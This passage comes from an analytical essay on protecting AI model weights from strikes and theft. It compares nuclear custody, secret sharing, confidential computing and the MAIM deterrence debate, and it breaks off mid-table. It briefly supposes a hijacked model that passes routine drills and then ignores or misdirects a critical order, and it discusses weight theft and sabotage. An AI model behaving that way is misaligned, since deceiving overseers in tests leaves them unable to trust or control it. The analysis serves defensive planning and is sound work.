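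No nuclear weapon is known to have been stolen, but that doesn't prove the precautions worked. An American security veteran told Bunn that before 1973 the United States had avoided losing a weapon only because nobody had tried to take one. Sokolski and Tertrais chose their four countries because each had gone through severe upheavals, so their cases show how custody can fail, but an AI owner can't use them to estimate c.

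### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

When a bomb is stolen, guards can discover that it is missing. Even this safeguard has failed. In 2007, an American aircraft flew from North Dakota to Louisiana carrying six nuclear-armed missiles that its crew thought were unarmed. *Nuclear Command and Control* reports that staff skipped or botched a series of checks, and that the warheads were missing for 36 hours. A proper count would have revealed the problem immediately. Counting copies of AI weights would not reveal a theft, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the originals in place.

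Nuclear material is a closer comparison in this respect. According to Bunn, American inventories listed 2.8 tons of plutonium and 3.2 tons of highly enriched uranium as unaccounted for. He thinks it very likely that none was stolen and that waste and overestimates of past production explain the gap, but the accounts were too poor for anyone to be certain. Better accounting can reduce that uncertainty for nuclear material, but it can't reveal that someone has copied a file.

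| | Bomb | Nuclear material | AI weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the owner can discover a theft | Counting the bombs | Measuring and accounting, with some error | Monitoring access and traffic |
| What the thief gains | One bomb | A fixed quantity | As many copies as the hardware allows |
| What the owner loses | One bomb | The same quantity | Exclusive control, but no copies |
| Whether recovery ends the danger | Yes, if the bomb is intact | Yes, if all of it is there | No, because other copies may exist |

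Large-scale nuclear dispersal is a poor precedent for dispersing AI copies because a thief gains something different from a single theft. Suppose each of 7,000 bombs had an independent one in 10,000 chance of being stolen in a year. The chance of losing at least one would be about 50 per cent. This would be a terrible risk, but the owner would lose only 0.7 bombs on average, and a successful thief would most likely have just one. If 7,000 copies of the same model faced the same odds, the chance of at least one theft would also be about 50 per cent, but a single theft would give the thief the entire system.

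An AI owner has less need to disperse on that scale, since a nuclear force may need hundreds of surviving warheads to carry out its plans, while one surviving file is enough to preserve a model. The owner can also use a stronger lock, because a sealed copy has no parts worth salvaging, whereas someone who holds a locked bomb can take it apart for its fissile material.

The lock protects a copy only while the copy is idle. A bomb can stay locked for 30 years, and even one used in war needs to be unlocked only shortly before it fires. A model that serves customers around the clock has its weights unlocked the whole time. An owner can therefore apply the nuclear method fully only to reserve copies that don't run in peacetime.

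## Can a copy be divided so that one captured site yields nothing?

If only one place holds the key to a sealed copy, the key is easy to lose, but each additional holder makes it easier to steal. The codes for nuclear weapons pose the same problem. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes a way around it for encrypted data in general.

His solution was *threshold splitting*, which divides a secret into n shares so that any k of them can rebuild it and fewer than k reveal nothing about it. If k is two or more, an adversary who captures one site learns nothing about the secret, and the owner can still rebuild it as long as k shares survive elsewhere.

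### How to split a number between six sites

Shamir starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock their documents in a cabinet that opens only if at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, one for each possible group of five, because every such group must face a lock that none of its members can open. Each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

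Arithmetic can achieve the same result with one number per person. Two points determine a straight line, so an owner can hide a secret in a line and let any two of six sites recover it. Suppose the secret is 5. The owner picks a line with a random slope and the value 5 at x = 0, then gives each site the line's value at a different nonzero x. The arithmetic wraps around like a clock with 13 hours, numbered 0 to 12. If the slope is 4, site x receives 5 + 4x on this clock.

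| Site | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 9 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 3 |

Sites 2 and 5 can recover the secret together. Their shares are 0 and 12, so the line rises by 12 in three steps, or 4 per step. Two steps back from site 2, the line's value is −8, which is 5 on the clock, so the secret is 5. A thief with only site 2's share can't work this out. The secret could just as well be 6, since a slope of 10 would also give site 2 a share of 0. Each of the 13 possible secrets fits that share with exactly one slope, so they all remain equally likely, however much computing power the thief has.

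To require k shares instead of two, the owner uses a curve that k points determine:

q(x) = a₀ + a₁x + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

The secret is a₀, and the owner chooses the other coefficients at random. The size of the clock must be a prime number larger than both the secret and the number of sites.

In *Safeguarding Cryptographic Keys*, Blakley independently found a geometric method at the same time. The secret is a point in space, and each share is a flat surface through that point. Enough surfaces together meet only at the secret point. Shamir considered this method somewhat less efficient than his own, but it gives the owner the same choice of k and n.

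### Six shares compared with four copies

Suppose each of six sites holds one share, and any two shares rebuild the secret. With the illustrative values used earlier, d = 0.3 and c = 0.02, the owner loses the secret only if an adversary destroys at least five shares. The chance of that is

d⁶ + 6·d⁵·(1 − d) = 1.1%

An adversary has to capture at least two shares, and the chance of that is

1 − (1 − c)⁶ − 6·c·(1 − c)⁵ = 0.6%

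Four full copies have a 0.8 per cent chance of loss and a 7.8 per cent chance of capture. Splitting makes capture almost 14 times less likely and loss only slightly more likely.

The next table shows how k affects the result for six sites. The last three columns give the expected loss as a multiple of D.

| Shares needed (k) | Chance that the owner can't rebuild | Chance that a thief can | Loss if C = D | Loss if C = 5D | Loss if C = 20D |
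|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07% | 11.4% | 0.115 | 0.572 | 2.284 |
| 2 | 1.1% | 0.57% | 0.017 | 0.039 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 7.0% | 0.015% | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.074 |
| 4 | 25.6% | 0.0002% | 0.256 | 0.256 | 0.256 |

The best arrangements of full copies had expected losses of 0.086, 0.288 and 0.700 for the same three values of C. Splitting lowers all three, and the improvement is greatest for an owner who fears capture most. With full copies, an owner who considers capture 20 times as bad as loss does best to keep only one, with a 30 per cent chance of losing it. With six shares and k = 3, that chance falls to 7 per cent, and capture is very unlikely.

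Shamir recommends n = 2k − 1, such as three shares out of five, so that the secret survives the loss of nearly half the shares and stays safe even if an opponent gets all but one of the rest. That rule gives equal weight to loss and theft, but in this example an adversary is 15 times as likely to destroy a share as to capture it, so the rule sets k too high. Requiring three shares out of five would leave a 16.3 per cent chance of losing the secret and a less than 0.01 per cent chance of its theft. An owner who fears theft more than destruction would choose a higher k.

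Splitting does not protect against an event that affects every site. With the regional war and the shared flaw from the earlier example, the chance of loss with k = 2 rises to 10.2 per cent and the chance of capture to 1.1 per cent. If C = D, the expected loss is 0.114, compared with 0.150 for the best number of full copies.

However, splitting changes the effect of using different software at different sites. When each site holds a full copy, a second kind of software gives a thief another chance to succeed, but with k = 2, a thief who finds a flaw in one site's software gets one useless share and has to find a second flaw elsewhere. The owner can therefore store one share on a smart card, another on paper in a safe and a third in a specialised security device without the variety making theft easier.

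If the six sites must split the 49 units of protection from the earlier example, each has a 10.9 per cent chance of capture. With k = 2, a thief has a 13.3 per cent chance of getting enough shares. Raising k to 3 lowers this to 2.0 per cent. If C = D, the expected loss is then 0.091, compared with 0.167 for the best number of full copies. An owner with a small security budget should therefore consider raising the threshold before closing sites.

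### Arrangements built from copies and splits

Threshold splitting is one of many ways to combine duplication with division. Mungamuru and Garcia-Molina describe arrangements built from two operations. *Copy* makes n identical copies, any one of which is enough to recover the data. *Split* divides the data into n parts, all of which are needed to recover it. An owner can apply one operation to the result of the other, for example by encrypting a file and then copying the encrypted version.

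They write each arrangement as a formula. Letters side by side mean someone needs both parts, and a plus sign means either alternative will do. In ab + bc, Alice and Carol each hold an encrypted copy (a and c), and Bob holds the one key that opens both (b). Bob can recover the data with Alice or with Carol, but Alice and Carol can't recover it without him.

Suppose an attacker has a 1/4 chance of breaking into each of the three, independently. The attacker needs Bob's key and at least one encrypted copy, so the chance of a successful break-in is

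2·(1/4)²·(3/4) + (1/4)³ = 7/64

This figure is the probability of a break-in, although the paper once calls it the probability of data loss. If each part also has a 1/4 chance of being destroyed, the probability of losing the data is 19/64, because the data are lost when either Bob's key or both encrypted copies are destroyed.

A single unencrypted copy would have a 16/64 chance of being captured and the same chance of being lost. The arrangement more than halves the risk of capture but slightly raises the risk of loss, because recovery always depends on Bob. With d = 0.3 and c = 0.02, the chance of capture is only 0.08 per cent, but the chance of loss is 36.3 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for one ordinary copy. An owner who encrypts every backup but keeps only one copy of the key makes the same mistake, since losing the key makes every backup unreadable.

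If the three people instead hold three shares, any two of which rebuild the data, both probabilities in the original example are 10/64, which is better than with a single copy. Mungamuru and Garcia-Molina note that their approach extends to threshold splitting, of which Copy (k = 1) and Split (k = n) are the extremes.

### How many blocks, and how many copies of each?

Levitin and colleagues study an owner who divides information into separately stored blocks and keeps reserve copies of each. They assume that nobody can use the information without every block, so a thief needs one copy of each. An attacker who wants to destroy the information only has to eliminate all the copies of one block. The owner can make theft harder by using more blocks and destruction harder by keeping more copies of each block.

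The owner also has to decide where to put each copy, and every extra copy costs money. Levitin and colleagues therefore treat storage cost as a third objective, alongside survival and security. They look for *non-dominated* arrangements, which can't be improved on one objective without doing worse on another. The number of possible arrangements grows very quickly, so they use a genetic algorithm, which starts with many candidates and repeatedly combines and alters the better ones. They demonstrate the method on two general examples. It produces a set of reasonable arrangements for the owner to choose from.

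A simpler version of their model shows the conflict. With x blocks and y copies of each, all at separate sites, the chance of loss is 1 − (1 − dʸ)ˣ and the chance of capture is (1 − (1 − c)ʸ)ˣ. The table gives both chances for the four ways of using six equally good sites, again with d = 0.3 and c = 0.02.

| Blocks | Copies of each | Chance of loss | Chance of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.07% | 11.4% |
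| 2 | 3 | 5.3% | 0.35% |
| 3 | 2 | 24.6% | 0.006% |
| 6 | 1 | 88.2% | Almost zero |

Each step down the table raises the risk of loss and lowers the risk of capture, so none of the four arrangements is better than another on both. But threshold splitting usually makes better use of the same sites. With two blocks and three copies of each, the owner needs one copy of each block to rebuild the information, and only nine of the 15 pairs of sites provide that. With six shares and k = 2, any pair is enough. The chance of loss falls from 5.3 to 1.1 per cent, while the chance of capture rises only from 0.35 to 0.57 per cent. If C is one, five or 20 times D, the best threshold in the earlier table gives a lower expected loss than any arrangement of blocks.

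The assumption that a thief needs every block holds much better for a key than for model weights, because a thief can't open anything with half of a well-made key, but part of a model may still be useful.

### Copying the file and splitting the key

An owner could apply Shamir's method to the weights themselves, but each share would be about as large as the original. Six shares of a two-terabyte model would take up 12 terabytes, and the owner would have to bring two of them together to rebuild the model.

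It is more practical to encrypt the weights, copy the encrypted file widely and split only the key. Mungamuru and Garcia-Molina make the same comparison for data split in two. Combining the data with a random sequence of equal length hides the data perfectly but doubles the amount to store, whereas encryption adds only a short key. A modern 256-bit key is 32 bytes long, so someone can write it down as 64 letters and digits, carry a share of it in a wallet or read the share out over a poor radio link.

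The owner must also decide whether to keep the shares beside the encrypted files. If each of six sites holds the file and one share, an adversary who captures any two sites can decrypt the file, and the chances are the same as before, 1.1 per cent for loss and 0.57 per cent for capture. Suppose instead that ten sites hold only the encrypted file, and six other people or institutions each hold one share, again with k = 2 and the same d and c. The chance of loss is still 1.1 per cent, since all ten files are very unlikely to disappear together. The chance of capture falls to 0.10 per cent, because an adversary has to steal the file separately from the two shares.

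Once the key is safe, extra copies of the file add very little risk. Even if an adversary is certain to steal an encrypted file, the chance of capture returns only to 0.57 per cent. The owner can therefore keep the file at sites unsuitable for readable weights, such as an ordinary commercial data centre or a foreign partner's archive.

This result relies on what Mungamuru and Garcia-Molina call the *perfect split assumption*, that someone missing one part learns nothing. Encryption doesn't guarantee this, because a thief might find a weakness in it or guess a badly chosen key. If a thief who has the file has a 1 per cent chance of opening it without the shares, the chance of capture with ten files rises from 0.10 to 0.29 per cent. Each new site then adds to the risk, although much less than a site with readable weights would.

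A thief who keeps an encrypted file can open it if the key leaks, even five years later. The owner can't prevent this by encrypting its own copies again with a new key, so it has to protect the old key for as long as the old model would be useful to an adversary.

### Why the shares need renewing

*Proactive secret sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) addresses an adversary who collects shares slowly. A scheme with k = 2 is safe only if the adversary captures at most one share over the secret's lifetime. That may be too much to expect when a key must stay secret for years.

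They let the holders replace their shares without changing the secret. In the earlier example, the holders could add a random line that equals 0 at x = 0, such as 6x. The combined line, 5 + 10x, still hides the number 5, but every share is different. Site 2 now holds 12 instead of 0, and site 5 holds 3 instead of 12. A thief who stole 0 from site 2 before the change and 3 from site 5 after it would calculate the secret as 11 instead of 5.

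The holders create the new line together. Each one picks a random line with the value 0 at x = 0 and secretly sends every other holder the number that holder needs. Each holder adds the numbers it receives to its old share, then erases the old share. The secret never exists in one place during the process.

Herzberg and colleagues give the example of a secret that has to last five years. If the holders renew their shares every week, an adversary has one week instead of five years to capture enough of them. Suppose each of six shares has a 2 per cent chance of capture per year and k = 2.

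| Renewal | Chance that a thief gets two matching shares in five years |
|---|---|
| Never | 10.7% |
| Every year | 2.8% |
| Every week | 0.06% |

These illustrative figures assume that thefts are independent and that each intruder leaves before the next renewal. An intruder who stays gets the site's new share too. Herzberg and colleagues assume that the system's managers can remove an intruder, for instance by restarting the machine with clean software, and their method helps honest holders notice an intruder who breaks the rules. To remove one who only reads and so goes unnoticed, the owner would need to reinstall each machine regularly, even if nothing looked wrong. Renewal also doesn't help if someone forgets to erase old shares from a backup disk, since two old shares still reveal the key.

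Their full method can detect an altered share and create a correct replacement that only the intended holder sees. A hijacker who controls one site therefore can't spoil the key unnoticed by submitting a false share, and surviving holders can issue a share to a new site after a strike.

However, the key can be rebuilt after more losses than the method for renewing shares is proven to withstand. Herzberg and colleagues count a machine that has crashed or been cut off as corrupted. They allow at most k − 1 corrupted holders in each period, and always fewer than half of all holders. If k = 2, two surviving holders out of six can still rebuild the key, but renewal is only proven to work if no more than one holder fails. An owner who wants the proof to cover the loss of two of six sites needs k = 3.

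The holders also need a shared clock and a channel on which messages reach everyone immediately, and an adversary may be able to disrupt both. *APSS*, by Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse, describes a method that doesn't need these timing assumptions and tolerates some attacks that slow machines or delay messages. Renewing shares during a war is still risky. If a site loses contact, misses a renewal and is later one of only two survivors, its old share won't match the other one. The owner may do better to stop renewing once an attack begins and accept a greater risk of theft for a few weeks.

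### A divided copy can't act

Any sealed copy takes time to put to use, and splitting its key adds another step because the owner must first gather enough shares, usually over communication links that the same attack may have cut.

Suppose each surviving share has some chance of reaching the place where the owner wants to rebuild the key. With six shares, k = 2 and d = 0.3, the chance of failure is as follows.

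| Chance that a surviving share arrives | Chance that the owner can't rebuild |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.1% |
| 80% | 6.3% |
| 50% | 31.9% |

If only half of the surviving shares arrive, the owner is slightly worse off than with a single running copy, which has a 30 per cent chance of being destroyed. If all the links fail together, the number of shares makes no difference.

A share of a key is small enough for a courier to carry by car, so the owner doesn't have to rely on the network. The trip might take a few hours but requires only a passable road. This is probably fast enough for a government that wants its tax system working again within a week, but much too slow for a system that has to stop an attack while it is happening.

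The choice of k also determines how many holders can block a rebuild. Shamir points out that one member can paralyse a group that requires everyone's consent. With k = 2, five of the six holders would have to refuse to prevent a rebuild. With k = 5, two would be enough, and an adversary could threaten or bribe them instead of stealing anything. Shamir also describes giving important people more than one share. In his example, any three shares are enough to sign a company's cheque, and the president holds three, each vice-president two and each other executive one. A head of government could receive enough shares to act alone, but a thief would then need to rob only that person.

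Rebuilding also ends the protection. In Shamir's company, the signing device makes a temporary copy of the key for each cheque and then destroys it, so the key exists only briefly. A model's weights stay readable while it runs, so once the owner decrypts them, that site holds a full copy that can itself be stolen or hijacked. The same applies during a practice rebuild, so the owner should usually test the procedure with a harmless file and a separate key, and only rarely with the real ones.

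An owner that needs an immediate response can combine the two methods. If it keeps one running copy, ten encrypted files and a separate key split into six shares with k = 2, it has a 0.3 per cent chance of permanently losing the system and a 2.1 per cent chance of capture. Four running copies have a slightly higher chance of permanent loss and almost four times the chance of capture. But the combined arrangement has a 30 per cent chance of being out of action until someone rebuilds the key, compared with 0.8 per cent for four running copies. The combined arrangement therefore suits an owner that could survive an interruption of hours or days.

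### Computing without rebuilding

Sites can sometimes compute with their shares without ever reassembling the secret. Herzberg and colleagues mention this use for digital signatures, where several machines jointly sign a document although none ever holds the signing key. In principle, sites could run an AI model the same way, with each holding only shares of the weights.

The sites can easily add two secrets without learning either one. Suppose the six sites also hold shares of a second secret, 3, on the line 3 + 2x. Site 1 adds its two shares, 9 and 5, and gets 1 on the 13-hour clock. Site 2 adds 0 and 7 and gets 7. These results lie on a line whose value at x = 0 is 8, the sum of the secrets 5 and 3.

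Multiplication is harder because when each site multiplies its two shares, the results lie on a curve that takes three points to determine, instead of the two that determine a line. The sites must exchange messages after a multiplication to get back to a straight line, or the number of sites they need will keep growing. Some other steps in a model, such as comparing two numbers, need several exchanges each.

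A large model needs so many of these exchanges that it runs very slowly when the sites are far apart. Suppose a model has 80 layers, each layer needs ten exchanges, and each exchange takes 20 milliseconds. The model would take 16 seconds to produce one token, or about three-quarters of a word. A 300-word answer would take nearly two hours, even if the calculations took no time. These values are illustrative, but experiments have also been slow. PUMA, a research system from 2023, took about five minutes to produce one token with a seven-billion-parameter model. Later systems that use graphics chips are much faster, but shared computation is still far too slow for a large model that serves many users. It could suit a small model that makes a few important decisions, such as whether to release a key.

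Needing a third site also makes the system easier to destroy. With six sites and k = 2, at least three have to survive and stay connected, so the chance of failure is at least 7.0 per cent instead of 1.1 per cent. No site has readable weights to steal, but an intruder who gains the right to give the system orders can still hijack it.

### Spreading the layers over several sites

A faster method gives each site some of the model's layers. The first site runs the user's request through its layers and sends the result to the second, and so on. If a model runs across four sites and each transfer takes 20 milliseconds, the transfers add 80 milliseconds per token, so a 300-word answer would take about half a minute longer.

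But this is what Mungamuru and Garcia-Molina call an *insecure split*, in which one part is valuable by itself. They have in mind a database divided by rows or columns, where a thief who takes half gets half the data. Similarly, a site that holds a quarter of a model's layers has the weights of those layers, which RAND warned might be dangerous by themselves.

Several stolen parts may also reveal the missing ones. An adversary inside the first and third sites can see everything that enters and leaves the second. If it records enough of this traffic, it could train a substitute for the second site's layers, probably at much lower cost than training a whole model. How well this would work depends on how many layers are missing and how much traffic the adversary can record.

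Spreading layers is also bad for survival, because the model needs every site.

| Arrangement | Chance that the model can't run | Chance that a thief gets at least one part | Chance that a thief gets every part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four full copies | 0.8% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Four parts, one copy of each | 76.0% | 7.8% | 0.00002% |
| Four parts, two copies of each | 31.4% | 14.9% | 0.0002% |

For the full copies, a "part" is the whole model. Even with eight sites, the divided model is slightly more likely to fail than a single full copy. Dividing the model makes the system much less reliable. It greatly improves secrecy if a quarter of the weights is useless to a thief, but otherwise it makes theft no harder. An owner can't easily tell in advance whether a quarter would be useful, so this method is better suited to a model too big for any one site than to defence against theft.

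### Protected hardware

*Confidential computing* keeps a full running copy at one site but tries to hide its weights from the site's host. The processor works in a sealed-off area called an enclave and encrypts what it writes to memory. Before the owner sends the key, the processor produces a signed statement, called an *attestation*, identifying itself and the software it is running. The host can switch the machine off but is not supposed to be able to read the weights.

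In 2025, several groups of academic researchers defeated this protection on widely used server processors by attaching inexpensive devices between the processor and its memory. The devices let them watch or alter the encrypted traffic and, in some cases, recover the keys that machines use to sign attestations. With such a key, an adversary could make an unprotected machine look protected and persuade the owner to send it the key that decrypts the weights. The attacks required physical access, and manufacturers generally don't promise to prevent attacks of that kind.

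That exclusion matters a great deal for dispersal, because a government that seizes a data centre on its own territory can open the machines and take as long as it likes. The protection is therefore weakest where the owner needs it most, at a distant site whose host the owner doesn't fully trust. Confidential computing can still make a break-in over the network much harder, and it limits what an ordinary administrator can see.

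A *secure weight module* would deal with physical access directly. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, describe it as specialised, tamper-resistant hardware that protects weights against theft or misuse. They interviewed leaders from industry, government and civil society and held a workshop to rank possible security projects. The module ranked eighth in importance and confidential computing fourth.

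The ranking is based on what more than 20 leaders and experts consider important, so it isn't evidence that anyone knows how to build such a module for a large model. Some of the authors work for companies that could profit from the paper's recommendations, but the interests they disclose mainly concern testing, auditing and monitoring AI agents. They present the module as something for others to design and build. One difficulty is that a module for a large model would have to enclose many chips, with their memory and connections, and still let out the heat, whereas a device that protects a key can be as small as a card.

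If it worked, an owner could safely keep more running copies. Suppose a module erases the weights when it detects tampering and stops nine out of ten captures, lowering c from 2 to 0.2 per cent. False alarms might raise the chance of destruction at each site from 30 to 32 per cent. If C = D, the best number of copies would be six, with an expected loss of 0.013, slightly lower than for six shares with k = 2. All six copies would be ready to act without waiting for a courier.

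But six identical modules would share any flaw. If an adversary found one that cancelled their protection, the chance of at least one capture would rise from 1.2 to 11.4 per cent, and the owner might not learn of the flaw until someone used it. Erasing the weights also helps an adversary that only wants to destroy the system, since setting off the sensors could be easier than bombing the building. An owner that uses such modules should therefore keep encrypted files elsewhere, with the key split among people who are far from the modules.

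## Which arrangements hold up against an opponent who can choose?

A state planning an attack would compare its options and choose the most promising. If it saw that bombing would fail, it could send thieves instead. The calculations so far left out this choice by giving each site fixed chances of destruction and capture, as if both attacks would come whatever the owner did.

Suppose the opponent can strike every site, try to steal the weights, or wait. A strike has a 50 per cent chance of destroying each copy, and the opponent loses 20 points in weapons and diplomatic damage whether or not it works. An attempted theft has a 5 per cent chance of success at each site, and the opponent loses 10 points for trying. The opponent gains 100 points for destroying or stealing the whole system and none for waiting. In the last row of the table, six sites each hold an encrypted file and one share of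 its key, and any two shares rebuild the key. All the values are illustrative.

| Arrangement | Strike | Steal | Wait | Opponent's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 30 | −5 | 0 | Strike |
| Two copies | 5 | −0.3 | 0 | Strike |
| Three copies | −7.5 | 4.3 | 0 | Steal |
| Four copies | −13.8 | 8.5 | 0 | Steal |
| Six sites with a split key | −9.1 | −6.7 | 0 | Wait |

The third copy makes a strike less attractive than theft, so the opponent switches to theft. The chance of capture rises from zero to 14.3 per cent, although the first two sites are as secure as before. If capture and losing the system are equally bad, the owner still benefits, because the chance of a successful attack falls from 25 per cent to 14.3 per cent. But the third copy is worth adding only if capture is less than 1.75 times as bad as losing the system. An owner who assumed that both attacks would come anyway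 would have put that limit at 2.8.

The opponent could also steal the weights and then strike, to become the only one with the system. Against three copies, striking would be worthwhile only if the opponent valued being the sole holder at more than 160.

The last row depends on how much the opponent values waiting. If the opponent expects the owner's system to dominate it, waiting might be worth −10, and theft at −6.7 becomes the best choice. Splitting the key makes both attacks less attractive, but it doesn't reduce the opponent's fear of being dominated.

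### Why theft is harder to deter than a strike

A strike on a data centre is visible, so the owner can threaten beforehand to punish whoever carries it out. In the example with two copies, a strike is worth 5 to the opponent, so an expected penalty of more than 5 deters it. With three copies, theft is worth less, at 4.3, but the owner can punish it only after noticing it and identifying the thief. If that happens one time in ten, the penalty has to exceed 43 to deter theft.

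Gekker and colleagues say the United States doesn't yet have a clear policy on penalizing foreign states that steal model weights or attack AI infrastructure. They propose a national AI deterrence strategy, which they rank tenth in importance among their projects, to commit the government to specific responses such as economic sanctions. The detailed framework would be largely classified, and adversaries would see a shorter, deliberately less specific statement. Such a threat should deter missile attacks better than it deters thieves who expect to go unnoticed.

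An undetected theft also leaves the owner overestimating its own strength. Suppose a state relies on an AI system to retaliate, and both sides think it has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding. An opponent would gain 60 units by attacking and lose 100 if the retaliation succeeded. Its expected loss of 90 exceeds the gain, so it doesn't attack. If it steals the weights and practises against them until the system's chance of success falls to 40 per cent, its expected loss falls to 40 and attacking becomes worthwhile. The owner still believes the chance is 90 per cent. If bombs had weakened the system by the same amount, the owner would have known and could have rebuilt it, warned its allies or negotiated.

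Drills would catch a copy that had stopped working, but they might miss a hijacked one. The hijacker could have it behave normally in every routine test, then ignore the one order that matters or carry it out against the wrong target.

The opponent might benefit from pretending to have stolen the weights. A false claim with a few convincing details could persuade the owner to withdraw a sound system, since the owner can't disprove the theft by checking that its files are still there.

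### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The fear of waiting too long is central to *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), the idea that rivals can deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed MAIM for the race towards superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The paper argues that no major power would do nothing while a rival built a system that might dominate it or escape human control.

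Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of possible attacks, in order of escalation. States would begin with espionage and covert measures, including stealing weights and sabotaging training. They could then move to open cyberattacks, for example on power or cooling, and only later to missile strikes on data centres. Beyond that, they could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend building data centres away from cities, so that a strike would endanger fewer civilians.

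They doubt that a state could protect itself from these threats by hardening its sites. A large underground data centre would take several times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost far more, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. Insiders and hackers could still get in afterwards. They also think it implausible that security for either the building or the file could withstand a superpower.

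MAIM is about AI projects, not AI systems that retaliate. Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) describe it as preemption and write that it "doesn't depend on retaliation". The threatened state tries to stop a rival's project before it succeeds, rather than keeping a force that can strike back after an attack.

This difference makes the debate less useful to an owner of a finished system. A project that loses its main data centre may be unable to continue training, but a finished model needs only one surviving file and enough chips to run it. Missiles could therefore stop a project without coming close to erasing an existing model. Several of the arguments below are stronger for one case than the other.

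### Can a rival find and stop a project?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) doubts that states can watch each other's progress well enough for MAIM to work. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, for example, the United States might mistake this for a push towards superintelligence and sabotage the project. A state could also miss a rival's new algorithm that needs few chips. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025, although they were paying close attention to Chinese AI. Arnold also expects development to be spread across many companies and sites, which makes it harder to follow.

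Spying can also lead to theft. Arnold notes that monitoring a rival's progress is hard to separate from stealing secrets to overtake it. An intruder who gets far enough into a network to test a model may also be close to the weights. An owner might therefore tolerate some spying to reassure its rivals, but it should let them inspect buildings and chips without giving them access to the files.

Other critics doubt that an attack would work even if the attacker knew where to aim. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that developers could distribute their computing, conceal it, or put it in hardened underground sites. They could also rebuild destroyed data centres or move training elsewhere. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also argues that sabotage would delay a project but not stop it. If someone damages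 a model during training, developers can return to an earlier saved version. It is also hard for malware to reach many kinds of hardware run by different operators. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached.

MIRI adds some evidence from tabletop exercises in which participants play governments and AI developers. The American and Chinese teams often covertly sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. MIRI acknowledges that the sample is limited, and people may take risks in a game that they wouldn't take in office. Still, a delay too short for a state trying to stop superintelligence could be enough for one that wanted to disable a deterrent for a single day.

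Michael Mazarr of RAND objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja emphasise that frontier development depends on enormous, hot data centres that are hard to bury. Both could be right, since an attacker might delay a leading project by hitting a few large sites and still leave hundreds where someone could store or run a finished model.

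*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missiles. A state would then have to choose between risking nuclear escalation and letting its rival continue.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They say most projections put months to years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also want inspections and checks on the location of chips, and argue that states can deter each other without precisely defining every forbidden step. This is a fair defence of trying to manage the danger, but it doesn't show that spies or inspectors would recognise a dangerous project in time.

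They answer that hardening takes time and money away from research, and that a project that hardened itself while refusing inspections would confirm its rivals' suspicions. They therefore advise states not to harden AI development in ways that look like a drastic escalation. This advice also matters to an owner who disperses copies purely for defence, because a rival may be unable to tell a reserve site from part of a secret attempt at dominance.

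Three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, objected in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that a state loses about as much by giving up a project as by having it sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage may not deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM could still steer a determined state away from the riskiest methods and make it devote resources to protection.

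### Closing one route can open another

Mazarr recommends almost the opposite of MAIM. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI development, and the United States to hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure and add redundancy. In his view, second-strike forces kept the peace during the Cold War, whereas MAIM would make the threat of a first strike permanent. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient.

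For an owner who wants its system to survive, these proposals are a better fit than MAIM. But Mazarr doesn't discuss how adding sites would affect the risk of weight theft. In the payoff table, dispersing full copies moves the owner from the rows where the opponent strikes to the rows where the opponent steals.

A rival may see stealing model weights as a good substitute for a strike. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that the gap between rivals' capabilities matters more than who reaches superintelligence first. If China always stayed nearly level with the United States, it would be unlikely to lose its position as a great power. Stolen weights could close such a gap. Wildeford and Delaney use this point to argue against MAIM, and a commenter who defends MAIM under their essay calls theft "arguably a type of maiming attack" for the same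 reason.

An owner who blocked both sabotage and theft could face a worse reaction. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. This danger should be smaller if the owner's system can only retaliate, since a rival that doesn't attack has less to fear from it. But the same weights might work equally well for an attack, so the owner would have to show, through inspections or limits on hardware, that it had not built a larger force.

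### Five arrangements compared

The next table compares five ways of keeping an AI system. It uses the same chances as before for each site: 30 per cent for destruction, 2 per cent for theft and 2 per cent for hijacking. The percentages in the table are illustrative and treat the sites as independent, and everything else in it is a judgement. Where the key is split, there are ten encrypted files and six separate key holders, any two of whom can rebuild the key.

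| Arrangement | Survival of a strike | Resistance to theft | Resistance to hijacking | Speed after an attack | Cost | Owner's control of every copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hardened site | Fair; all depends on one site | Good; 2% chance of theft | Fair; no other copy to outvote it | Immediate, if it survives | High | Strong |
| Seven full running copies, two of which must agree | Very good; 0.4% chance that too few survive | Poor; 13.2% | Good; 0.8% chance that enough are hijacked | Immediate | Very high | Weak |
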